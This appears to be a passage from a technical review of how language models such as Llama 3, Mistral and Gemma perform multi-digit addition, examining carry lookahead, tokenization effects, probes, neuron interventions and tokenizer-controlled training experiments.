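Number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units, and let tᵢ be the sum of the digits in column i. When k numbers are added, the carry into column i is at least ⌊tᵢ₋₁/10⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. It is larger only if column i − 1 itself receives a large enough carry, and the most it can receive is c_max = ⌊9k/10⌋. The rule therefore considers two values for the carry,

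ĉᵢ ∈ {⌊tᵢ₋₁/10⌋, ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + c_max)/10⌋},

and picks one at random if they differ. The digit it writes is the last digit of tᵢ + ĉᵢ.

For two numbers, c_max = 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 4 + 9 = 13. The carry into the hundreds is ⌊13/10⌋ = 1 without a carry from the units and ⌊14/10⌋ = 1 with one, so the rule gives a carry of 1 in both cases. The predicted hundreds digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the first digit of the correct answer, 440.

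In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 4 + 5 = 9. The carry into the hundreds is ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 if the units don't carry and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1 if they do. The rule doesn't use the units digits, so its hundreds digit is a guess between 3 and 4. The units do carry, since 7 + 5 = 12, which makes the tens carry too and gives 402.

The rule predicts which sums the model may get wrong and which two digits it may write. We can't predict GPT-3.5's wrong fourth digit that specifically. When adding two numbers, every error the rule predicts would also count as a close carry error.

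### Five kinds of carry

Mistral 7B and the Gemma models write a three-digit answer one digit at a time, while Llama 3 8B writes it in one forward pass. The conference version of *The Lookahead Limitation* tested these models on five sets of 100 sums, with no solved examples in the prompt. The percentages show how often each model wrote the correct first digit.

| Tens digits | Carry from the units? | Example | Rule | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
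|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum below 9 | No | 231 + 124 = 355 | Certain | 100% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Sum below 9 | Yes | 236 + 125 = 361 | Certain | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Sum above 9 | Either | 252 + 163 = 415 | Certain | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum to 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 = 401 | Guess | 77% | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Sum to 9 | No | 256 + 142 = 398 | Guess | 71% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

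The single-digit models made nearly all their errors where the tens digits sum to 9, as the rule predicts. Their wrong answers typically had an incorrect first digit, followed by digits that brought the answer close to the correct one. A model that missed the carry in 246 + 155 would write 391, not 301, and one that wrongly added a carry in 256 + 142 would write 400.

But these models did better than the rule allows. Suppose a model doesn't use the units digits and adds a carry in a share q of the sums whose tens digits sum to 9. It will be right in a share q of the sums that need the carry and 1 − q of those that don't, so its average accuracy across the two sets will be 50% whatever q is. This assumes that the two sets have similar hundreds and tens digits. Mistral averaged 74%, Gemma 2 2B about 72% and Gemma 2 9B 87%, so they must have used the units digits to some extent, though not reliably.

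The paper attributes Gemma 2 9B's 94% to a tendency to add the carry in uncertain cases. If the model had no access to the units digits, that tendency would have pushed its score on the sums without a carry far below 50%, but it scored 80%.

### 97.4% or 95%?

For random sums of two numbers, the paper predicts that a model following the rule will get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. The sum of two digits can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and the rule has to guess at only one of them:

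(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 ≈ 0.974.

This treats all 19 values as equally likely, which they are not. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, only one sums to 0, while ten sum to 9. With random digits, the rule therefore has to guess 10% of the time, and its expected accuracy is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

A model could do slightly better by never adding a carry when the tens digits sum to 9, since two random units digits produce a carry only 45% of the time. That would raise its expected accuracy to 95.5%, the maximum on such sums for any model that doesn't use the units digits.

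| Model | Version of the paper | No solved example | One solved example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Preprint | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 7B | Preprint | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Conference | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Conference | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Conference | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The preprint describes its range of 94.6% to 98.0% as matching the prediction of 97.4% almost exactly. The match is worse with the corrected prediction of 95%. Each figure comes from about 5,000 sums, with a standard error of at most about 0.4 percentage points. Six of the ten figures are above 95.5%, so the rule is not the upper bound the paper takes it to be.

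Overall accuracy is a weak test of the rule, because a model can score 95% by failing on sums other than those the rule predicts. In the five sets, Mistral made no errors on the first digit unless the tens digits summed to 9. Errors on those sums alone should have reduced accuracy on random sums by less than 3 percentage points, but without a solved example its accuracy fell by 6. Either the small sets were easier in some other way or more than half of its errors had another cause.

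### Evidence from inside the models

If a model looks only one column ahead, its activations just before it writes the hundreds digit should contain information about the tens but not the units. To test this, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann trained linear probes on 4,500 sums and tested them on another 500. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes recovered the hundreds digit of the answer with high accuracy and the tens digit less well. Accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, where chance is 10%. In Llama 3, the probes recovered all three digits, as expected, since the model was about to write all three.

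The low score for the units digit is only moderate evidence that the model ignores the units. To predict a carry, a model needs to represent whether the units digits add up to at least 10, not the units digit of the result. A probe trained to detect the carry itself would be a better test. In their work on output tokens, Baeumel and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch also partly represent later digits, the adjacent one best.

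An intervention on Gemma 2 9B gives stronger evidence that the next column matters. It uses groups of neurons that *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) had identified by how well their activations distinguish digit pairs in one column. Gemma 2 9B had a large group for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that was prominent in only four layers, and none for the units.

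While Gemma 2 9B worked on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578, the experimenters replaced the activations of its tens group with those from sums such as 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. Over 200 such pairs, the probability of the original first digit (5 in this example) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher (6) rose by 48.8 points. The tens group therefore helps determine whether the model adds a carry to the hundreds.

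The absence of a units group is weaker evidence, because *Modular Arithmetic* selected the neurons using only sums without carries and could have missed a neuron that responds only when the units produce a carry.

### From two numbers to eleven

With more numbers to add, the carry can take more values and the rule has to guess more often. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. With four numbers, the rule is unsure whenever a column sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. More generally, with k numbers (up to ten) and random digits, it has to guess in a share (k − 1)/10 of cases. Its expected accuracy is then

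1 − (k − 1)/20,

which gives 85% for four numbers and 55% for ten. The paper again treats all column sums as equally likely, and predicts 87.8% and 55.5%.

The preprint tested the models on 5,000 sums of three-digit numbers for each number of operands. Without a solved example, accuracy on the whole answer fell almost to zero.

| Numbers added | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
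| 2 | 93.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 5.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| 11 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Limited lookahead can't explain all of this fall. The units digit of an answer doesn't depend on any carry, yet Mistral's accuracy on it dropped from 95.4% with two numbers to 32.9% with six. With six numbers, Mistral got the first digit right 64.3% of the time, so at least 31% of its answers had the right first digit but the wrong units digit. With eleven numbers, its accuracy on the first digit was only 5.4%, far below the predicted 54%. The paper suggests that models may have seen few sums this long in training.

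Boundary mismatches don't explain Llama 3's drop in accuracy well either. Its operands are single tokens, but a four-digit answer takes two, as in 139|3. Llama 3 still got 95.5% of all three-number sums right, though about 89% of them would have four-digit answers if the operands were random. Its accuracy collapsed only with four or more numbers.

The rule's predictions for several numbers also depend on its random guesses between two possible carries, one of which is often much more likely. For example, if the tens digits of three numbers sum to 9 or 19, any carry from the units will increase the carry into the hundreds, and three random units digits produce a carry 78% of the time. A model that used only the next column, but always chose the more likely carry, could be correct about 97% of the time with three numbers and 95% with four. Looking one column ahead therefore need not cause a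 steep fall in accuracy.

Another explanation concerns the order in which models learn the digits. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small models with single-digit tokenization to add four numbers. The models learned the highest digit first, even when they had to write the answer backwards, starting with the units. Writing backwards removes the need to look ahead, but the models that wrote in the normal order learned faster, so looking ahead was probably not the main difficulty for these models. Zhao and colleagues argue that models first learn the digits that are easiest to predict from correlations in the training data.

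### One digit or one token?

Llama 3 had no trouble with cascading carries in three-digit answers, because each answer fits in one token. To make it look past the end of a token, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann gave it six-digit numbers, such as

231|234 + 124|514 = 355|748.

Before it can write 355, the model must determine whether 234 + 514 produces a carry. The experiment used three sets of 100 sums and measured accuracy on each digit of the answers. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the thousands digit, the last digit of the first token, dropped sharply when the carry came from the tens through the hundreds. The conference version gives the figures for Llama 3 70B.

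| Carry into the thousands | Example | Thousands digit correct (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 111234 + 111514 = 222748 | 79% |
| Directly from the hundreds | 111721 + 111435 = 223156 | 67% |
| From the tens, through the hundreds | 111382 + 111634 = 223016 | 48% |

Llama 3's reliable lookahead is shorter than a token. If it were a whole token, the last two sets should have been about equally easy, because 721 + 435 = 1156 and 382 + 634 = 1016 both produce a carry, and the next token of each number contains all the digits needed to determine it.

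The paper describes a lookahead of one digit, which is accurate only if we count from the end of the token being written. Llama 3 can use the units column when it chooses a hundreds digit in the same token. By the paper's account, a model with single-digit tokens uses two columns in each forward pass, the one it is writing and the next, while Llama 3 uses four.

The six-digit test has no set in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 with no incoming carry, so we can't calculate the average that showed Mistral and Gemma using the units digits to some extent. Llama 3 70B also got the first digit wrong in 30% of the sums without any carries, so carries don't explain all of its errors on this task.

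Rough estimation could produce the same errors as a one-digit lookahead. A model might estimate the total of the remaining digits and be less reliable when that total is close to the point where a carry begins. For Llama 3, 1016 is much closer to 1000 than 1156 is. For Mistral and Gemma, when the tens digits add to 9, the remaining digits always total between 90 and 108, which is close to 100. This would fit *The Shape of Addition*, which found that errors on sums of three numbers cluster near such points.

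Sums like 501 + 502 = 1003 in the second token would distinguish the two explanations. The hundreds digits add to 10, so a model that uses the next digit should reliably predict the carry. A model that estimates the total should often get the carry wrong.

### Does the limit hold regardless of tokenization?

Models with single-digit tokens and models with three-digit tokens make similar errors, which is evidence that the tokenizer is not the only cause. The models also differ in developer, training data and design. These differences are less of a problem here than when researchers attribute a difference between models to the tokenizer, because the pattern appeared despite them. However, the similar errors could still have different causes in different models.

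Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues tried nearly the same intervention on Llama 3 8B as the one on Gemma 2 9B. They inserted the tens activations from sums such as 347 + 482 into sums such as 347 + 231. The probability of 528, with the new tens digit but no carry, rose much more than that of 628, with the carry. They conclude that Llama 3 probably handles carries outside the group of neurons for the tens. In Gemma, the tens group passes on the carry. The two models may therefore predict carries in different ways, even if both fail on cascading ones.

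Even if every model had the same limit, the errors would still depend on the tokenizer. Take a sum of two six-digit numbers with a six-digit answer. A single-digit model must predict a carry at almost every step, and a digit sum of 9 can cause an error in any of four columns, from the tens to the ten thousands. (The units column never receives a carry.) Llama 3 must predict only the carry into its first token, so only a digit sum of 9 in the hundreds column can cause an error. If the models guess at random in these cases, the expected accuracy is about 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% for the single-digit model and 95% for Llama 3.

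The errors would also occur in different positions. In Llama 3, they should start at the last digit of a token, where GPT-3.5's off-by-one errors also fell. So the limit may come from the computation, while the tokenizer determines which carries exceed it.

The order in which a model writes an answer's digits also matters, and Mistral, Gemma and Llama 3 all write from left to right. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) examines masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its digits in any order. When these models began with the digits they were most confident about, they could do well on ordinary sums but fail on long cascades. Making them start with the units digit restored accuracy on long cascades for one training method, but many errors remained with another.

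Some models that write out their working also handle long cascades well. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three versions of a model got 96.8–100% of sums right when a carry passed through every column. They did worst, at 65.6–73.8%, on sums whose digits suggested a long cascade but did not produce one. These results support the view that cascading carries are difficult mainly when a model has to predict them.

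Retokenizing the numbers could test the tokenizer's role within one model. Suppose Llama 3 adds two seven-digit numbers whose sum also has seven digits. With L2R groups, cascading carries should cause errors in the ten-thousands digit, the last digit of the first token. With R2L groups in both the question and the answer, the errors should move to the millions and thousands digits. If they stayed in the ten-thousands digit, the one-digit rule would be wrong for Llama 3.

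To compare tokenizers, an experimenter would have to train models with the same design on the same text, varying only how numbers are split. All the models would answer the same long sums. For each column whose digits sum to 9, the test would need equal numbers of sums with and without an incoming carry, so that a model that habitually adds carries could not be mistaken for one that computes them. The test should also vary how far to the right the carry starts and record the first wrong digit.

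The one-digit rule predicts that every model, whatever its token length, will start to fail when a carry begins two digits past the end of the token it is writing. If models instead look one token ahead, a three-digit model should handle any cascade that begins in the next token and fail only on longer ones. Baeumel and colleagues point out that models with different output tokens have trained on different tasks, so neither result would compare skill alone. They call the lookahead limit only "one candidate" for a weakness that arises when a task requires more than the training directly rewards.

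## Llama 3 on numbers that fit in one token

Llama 3 has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. In a sum such as 347 + 231 = 578, each number is a single token, so errors can't come from how a number is split. The model also produces the answer in one forward pass, so it never has to carry between output tokens.

Small sums also show what the model has learned about digits that it never receives separately. Llama 3 receives 347 as a single token, and nothing in the input marks it as more like 357 than like 912. If the model's errors still depend on the digits, it must have learned about digits in training. It may even add them column by column, but other methods could also produce such errors.

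The tokenizer still has some influence here, because it forces Llama 3 to work out the whole answer at once.

### Errors of exactly 10 or 100

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, all with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it was not the units digit.

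Their example is 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, where the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. They argue that if the model added whole values imprecisely, its errors would cluster around the correct answer, so 834 would be a common mistake and 633 a rare one. GPT-4o made similar errors on much longer sums (the paper gives their length as both 15 and 20 numbers).

The multiples of ten are better evidence than the 80%, because an answer that is off by one, such as 834, also usually has a single wrong digit.

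An error that is a multiple of ten can also come from a wrong carry. The units digits of seven numbers can sum to as much as 63, so the carry into the tens can be anything from 0 to 6. A model that added every column correctly but misjudged this carry by one would be off by 10. Levy and Geva do not separate such errors from misread digits.

Llama 3 also had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It got 6% of the pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. A model that compared rough magnitudes should find 121 and 821 much easier to compare than 121 and 122, but Llama 3 made the most errors when the hundreds differed.

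### Reading digits off a circle

To look for digits inside the model, Levy and Geva trained circular probes, which place the b possible values of a digit in base b evenly around a circle. The digit t belongs at the point

circle_b(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)).

In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, and 9 is next to 0. The probe itself is a matrix P with two rows, which turns the model's activations h for a number into a point in the plane. Training chooses P to minimise

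Σ ‖P h − circle_b(t)‖²,

where the sum runs over the training numbers and t is the digit that the probe should read. To read a digit, the probe measures the angle of P h and finds the nearest digit. An angle of 110°, for example, gives 110/36 ≈ 3.06, so the digit is 3.

Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit position and layer, using 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, and tested the probes on the other 200. They counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. From layer 3 onwards, the average accuracy in base 10 was 0.91 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for Mistral 7B. Mistral tokenizes each digit separately, so the digits are recoverable under both kinds of tokenization. Accuracy in other bases was much lower, typically no more than 0.2, though base 5 did better than most.

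A probe that placed all the numbers on one circle of 2,000 points was right less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva conclude that the models represent digits and not whole values, but this probe had a harder task than one that reads a digit. Neighbouring numbers on its circle are only 0.18° apart, so it would have to be 200 times as precise.

A better-suited probe can recover whole values. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe from waves of many different periods and used it to read the numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly in nearly all the models they tested, including Llama 3. They used only the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any layer has processed them. The two findings are compatible because a number's digits determine its value.

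Levy and Geva then edited the digits to test whether Llama 3 uses them. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by five, so editing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. They used prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which the model normally answers with 375, and made the edit in layer 3. They repeated this for each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

The model gave exactly the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds and units digits and in 10% for the tens. Another 47% to 50% of the answers were close to the intended number, for example because the edited digit changed by four or six. Swapping in a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the edits had an effect. But if the model relied on these circles alone, the edits should have worked nearly every time. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also store numbers in other ways, or that some information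 had moved on before layer 3.

Adding zero only requires the model to copy a number, so the edits are evidence about how Llama 3 stores numbers but don't show how it adds them.

### Could similar tokens explain the errors?

Errors that look like digit mistakes might come from the way a model chooses its output. After the last layer, the model compares its activations with a vector for every token, and the best match gets the highest score. If the vectors for 823 and 833 are similar, a small inaccuracy in the activations could make the model output 823 instead of 833. This would look like a mistake in the tens column, even if the model had never added the tens.

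Numbers that share digits have related embeddings. In *Convergent Evolution*, a probe on Llama 3 8B's embeddings recovered the last digit of numbers from 0 to 999 with essentially perfect accuracy. But Llama 3 8B has separate vectors for its output tokens, so this is only indirect evidence that the model confuses similar answers.

A model can learn this similarity without doing arithmetic. The same paper describes models with 300 million parameters, trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages with Llama 3's tokenizer. A probe for the last digit scored 85.4, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Replacing the numbers in each passage with numbers from other documents lowered the score to 28.8. Drawing every number at random according to its overall frequency lowered it to chance. A model whose context never contained more than one number token still scored 45.0, so the words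 around a number must carry information about its last digit.

Some evidence suggests that the digit information inside the model does not come only from the token embeddings. Levy and Geva's probes, trained only on numerals, also decoded the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" written as words, which contain none of the numeral tokens, with 68.6% accuracy in the best layer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a study of three-digit sums, the digits became easier to tell apart in later layers, just before the model answered.

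Imprecise embeddings of the numbers being added seem to explain few errors in Llama 3 8B. Kadlčík and colleagues found that the model got 0.24% of sums of two numbers below 500 wrong, and about 8% of those errors involved a number that their probe had decoded incorrectly. In a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters, they adjusted the embeddings of the four incorrectly decoded numbers (0, 4, 977 and 999) to fit the general pattern. This lowered the error rate on additions involving those numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%. Imprecise embeddings can therefore cause errors, but the experiment did not test whether the model confuses numbers with similar embeddings.

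### Off by ten without a carry

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) comes closer to testing the output explanation. It tested GPT-J on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, where every number and every answer was a single token. GPT-J got 80.5% right. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference in how often answers were 10 too low between problems whose units digits add to at least 10 and other problems. If missed carries caused these errors, they should be more common in the first group. The researchers also found that GPT-J's scores for the possible answers rose and fell with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also scored highly.

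They explain this by how GPT-J represents numbers. It places each number on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a line. To add two numbers, it combines their positions on each circle, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

A rough calculation illustrates why such a model would often miss by 10. Suppose it scores each candidate answer by how well it agrees with the correct one on the four circles, with equal weights and ignoring the line. A candidate that is wrong by δ then scores

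S(δ) = cos(2πδ/2) + cos(2πδ/5) + cos(2πδ/10) + cos(2πδ/100).

| Candidate is wrong by | S |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 4.00 |

An answer that is off by 1 scores badly, while one that is off by 10 scores almost as well as the correct answer. An answer that is off by 100 ties with the correct answer, and only the line can separate the two. A small amount of noise would therefore produce errors of 10 and 100, the same pattern that Levy and Geva found in Llama 3, even though this model doesn't add columns or carry.

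Llama 3 may not add this way, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circles and line explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's answers than of GPT-J's, and they suspect that Llama also uses other methods.

Answers with a 9 in the tens place would help decide between the explanations. Suppose the correct answer is 395. On the circles, 405 and 385 are equally close to it. But 405 shares only its last digit with 395, so a model that confuses tokens with the same digits should answer 385 or 305 much more often than 405. A wrongly added carry could also give 405, so the test should use sums whose units digits are too small to suggest a carry. Levy and Geva's 80% figure doesn't help here, because an answer that is 10 too high has only one wrong digit about nine times in ten.

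### A bag of heuristics

The same errors can have several explanations, so other researchers have looked for the neurons that produce the answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B on problems with numbers up to 300 and single-token answers. The model got 97% of the additions and 96% of the subtractions right.

Researchers ran Llama 3 on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activations with its activations from another problem, such as 21 + 17. They considered the component important if this greatly changed the probabilities of the two problems' answers. A few attention heads, which move information between tokens, copied the numbers and the operation to the final position. The MLP layers, which process each position separately, then computed the answer there.

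To check that they had found the important components, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of all the others with averages. The remaining components scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is the result of averaging every component. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough to get the answers right.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions when the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, for example when the first number leaves 2 after division by 5, or to a digit pattern, for example when the result has 5 in the tens place. Nikankin and colleagues listed the problems that should activate a neuron under each rule and compared them with the problems that activated it most. If at least 60% matched, they counted the neuron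 as following the rule. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

For 226 − 68 = 158, several such rules each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. To test it, they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points from about 95% on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The fall was only partial because other rules still supported the correct answer.

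They also compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On the wrong ones, the neurons together promoted the correct answer less strongly, even though slightly more neurons applied on average, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. The same collection of rules can get one sum right and the next wrong, depending on how strongly each neuron responds. This is very different from a child's bug, where a faulty rule produces a particular wrong answer.

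One neuron in the last layer could produce digit-like errors directly. Nikankin and colleagues classify it as responding to sums with a 6 in the tens place. The ten numbers it promotes most include 164, 464, 364 and 963, so when the correct answer is 164, it also promotes answers that are off by 200 and 300. This fits the idea that tokens with shared digits compete at the output, but a model that computed the tens digit separately would also need neurons that promote every number with a 6 in the tens place.

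### A separate group of neurons for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues argue that Llama 3 is more organised than this. They looked for neurons that respond to the digits in one column, whatever the other digits are. For example, a units neuron should respond similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all have 7 + 1 in the units column.

They measured this with the Fisher score. For one neuron and one column, let c stand for a pair of digits, n_c for the number of sums with that pair, and μ_c and σ_c² for the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those sums. With μ as the overall mean, the score is

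F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²,

where both sums run over the digit pairs. The score is high if the activation differs a lot between digit pairs but little among sums with the same pair. Baeumel and colleagues used 1,000 additions without carries and assigned neurons with high scores to groups for the units, tens and hundreds.

They then swapped one group's activations between two sums. For 347 + 231 = 578, they inserted the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units digit, the model should answer 573. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended answer across 200 pairs of sums.

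| Group swapped | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 24% | 44% |
| Tens | 33% | 15% | 54% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 33.5% | 51.5% |

All three models read and write each of these numbers as a single token, so the tokenizer did not separate the digits. Similar token vectors alone would not explain why a group of neurons chosen for its response to one column changes mainly that column's digit in the answer. The experiment is therefore the best evidence here that Llama 3 processes digits separately.

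However, the separation is far from complete. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped the units group in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 78.9 percentage points. The intended answer gained 30.9 of those points, and other combinations of the two sums' digits gained about 18. The remaining 30 points must have gone to answers with at least one digit found in neither sum at that position. Baeumel and colleagues report only the combinations, so it is unclear which digits were wrong.

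The experiment also doesn't rule out the circles. A neuron that follows a circle with a period of 10 responds only to the units digit, so it would score highly as a units neuron. One that follows a circle with a period of 100 responds mostly to the tens digit and only slightly to the units digit.

### Are the two accounts rivals?

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers describe the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues count "the tens digit of the result is 5" as a heuristic, while Baeumel and colleagues would put a neuron that responds to this pattern in the tens group. Baeumel and colleagues plotted the responses of the highest-scoring neurons in each group and found several that fit both descriptions. One in the units group responded to even results, and one in the hundreds group responded to results from 900 to 999. They suggest that heuristics may be parts of the digit groups,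 though they call this analysis preliminary.

Some heuristics depend on more than one digit column. A range from 150 to 180 includes several tens digits, and a remainder on division by 7 depends on all the digits. If neurons that implement such heuristics contribute much to the model's answers, an unordered bag of heuristics is the better description. Counting how many of the important neurons depend on only one column would help settle this.

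The two studies also chose their neurons differently. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer and needed about 1.5% of the neurons in each layer. Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons for sensitivity to digits, so their three digit groups in Llama 3 8B together include 60.3% of the neurons in the layers concerned. Many of these neurons probably have little effect on the answer.

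Neither account explains how Llama 3 carries. When Baeumel and colleagues inserted the units activations from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578, the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, the answer with a carry. As with the tens, the carry seems to come from outside the digit group. Separate digit groups are therefore not enough to show that Llama 3 follows the written method children use, because that method also links the columns.

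### The same test on Gemma 2

All four models that Nikankin and colleagues studied combine digits into larger tokens. They warn that their conclusions might not hold for models with single-digit tokens, because methods like column addition depend on separating a number into digits. Baeumel and colleagues repeated their search on Gemma 2 9B, which gives each digit its own token.

For the same kind of sum, Gemma had no units group and only a short-lived tens group, while its hundreds group contained 70–90% of the neurons in each of the later MLP layers. Swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the other sum's hundreds digit by about 91 percentage points, which is unsurprising because the swap replaced most of the neurons.

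Llama 3 had a group for every column, so tokenization may change how a model organises the computation as well as where errors appear. Baeumel and colleagues attribute the difference to the output tokens. They did not look for heuristics in Gemma's neurons, so Nikankin and colleagues' question about single-digit models is still unanswered.

### How token size changes what a model learns

*Convergent Evolution* tests the effect of token size on 300-million-parameter models trained from scratch only on addition. All the models used three-digit tokens. Some added numbers of up to nine digits, which can take several tokens. Others added only numbers whose sum was at most 999, so every number was a single token. Each task had four training runs, with two optimizers (methods of adjusting the weights) and two random starting points.

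All four models learned nearly the same representation with nine-digit addition, and probes recovered remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With single-token addition, the probes stayed near chance and the representations varied from run to run. A circular probe for the last digit scored 84% on a nine-digit model and 11% on a single-token model (chance is 10%).

The paper explains the difference by what each output token requires. When a sum takes several tokens, each output token is

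cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the corresponding input tokens and γᵢ is a carry of 0 or 1. For example, 456 + 789 = 1245, so the model has to write 245 and carry 1. The numbers wrap around at 1,000, which favours representing them on circles whose periods divide 1,000, such as 2, 5 and 10. Sums of at most 999 never wrap around, so they give the model no such reason to learn about digits.

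Llama 3 learned about digits, possibly from the ordinary text or the longer numbers in its training data. Its behaviour on small sums may therefore depend partly on how the tokenizer splits longer numbers, even though each number in the test is a single token.

The nine-digit and single-token tasks also differed in how often examples repeated. The single-token task had only about 500,000 pairs of numbers, those with a sum of at most 999, and the models saw each pair roughly 1,000 times. This repetition could have encouraged them to memorise sums rather than use digits. With one of the optimizers, only one of the two runs learned to add pairs it had not seen in training. The paper's six-digit experiment avoids this problem because it gave both models the same task. Only the model with three-digit tokens learned the remainders in that experiment.

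## Models trained alike except for their tokenizer

The small models in *Convergent Evolution* learned different things about digits depending on how their tokenizers split numbers. To detect this kind of effect, an experimenter has to train from scratch several models that differ only in their tokenizers. Regrouping the digits in a trained model's input can't reveal it, because the model has already learned to add.

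Training from scratch also prevents unfamiliar tokenization from lowering performance, which probably explains why single digits worked badly in Llama 3 but well in Hugging Face's own models.

### Hugging Face's trained models

Hugging Face trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters each, all with the original Llama design, on the same mixture of web text, mathematics and code, about 120 billion tokens. The tokenizers were GPT-2's (pure BPE), Llama 3's (L2R chunks of three), an R2L version of Llama 3's, and DeepSeek's (single digits). The test covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division on whole numbers and decimals, and each prompt included five solved examples.

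| Digits | Pure BPE | L2R chunks of three | R2L chunks of three | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Single-digit tokenization performs clearly better on numbers with three or more digits. A three-digit whole number is one token under both L2R and R2L chunking, so token boundaries inside the numbers in the question can't explain the advantage at that length.

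The scores are averages over all four operations, which makes them hard to interpret. If the test contained equal numbers of each, a model that got 28% of the five-digit additions and subtractions right and every multiplication and division wrong would score 0.14.

Training on R2L chunks gave mostly significant improvements over L2R, except in multiplication. Llama 3 also improved on addition when Hugging Face regrouped its digits. Hugging Face also trained a model on an R2L version of GPT-2's tokenizer, which still splits many of the chunks irregularly, and saw little benefit. The differences between tokenizers were smaller on simple word problems, but single digits and chunks of three generally beat BPE there too.

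Two models with the same tokenizer can also score differently, because training involves random choices such as the initial weights. To estimate this noise, Hugging Face picked the tokenizer whose scores varied most and trained three more models with it, changing only the random seed. It assumed that the standard deviation of the four scores on each task was an upper limit for every tokenizer. With only four runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four times the measured one.

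The table also allows a rough check on how much small gaps mean. L2R and R2L scored 0.72 and 0.75 on one-digit whole numbers, even though these numbers, their sums and their products are single tokens under both schemes. The gap of 0.03 may be noise or an indirect effect of training on longer numbers. Either way, the equally small gaps between BPE and the three-digit schemes at five digits are weak evidence that one is better. The 0.15 lead of single-digit tokenization on three-digit numbers is much harder to dismiss.

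### What cannot all stay equal

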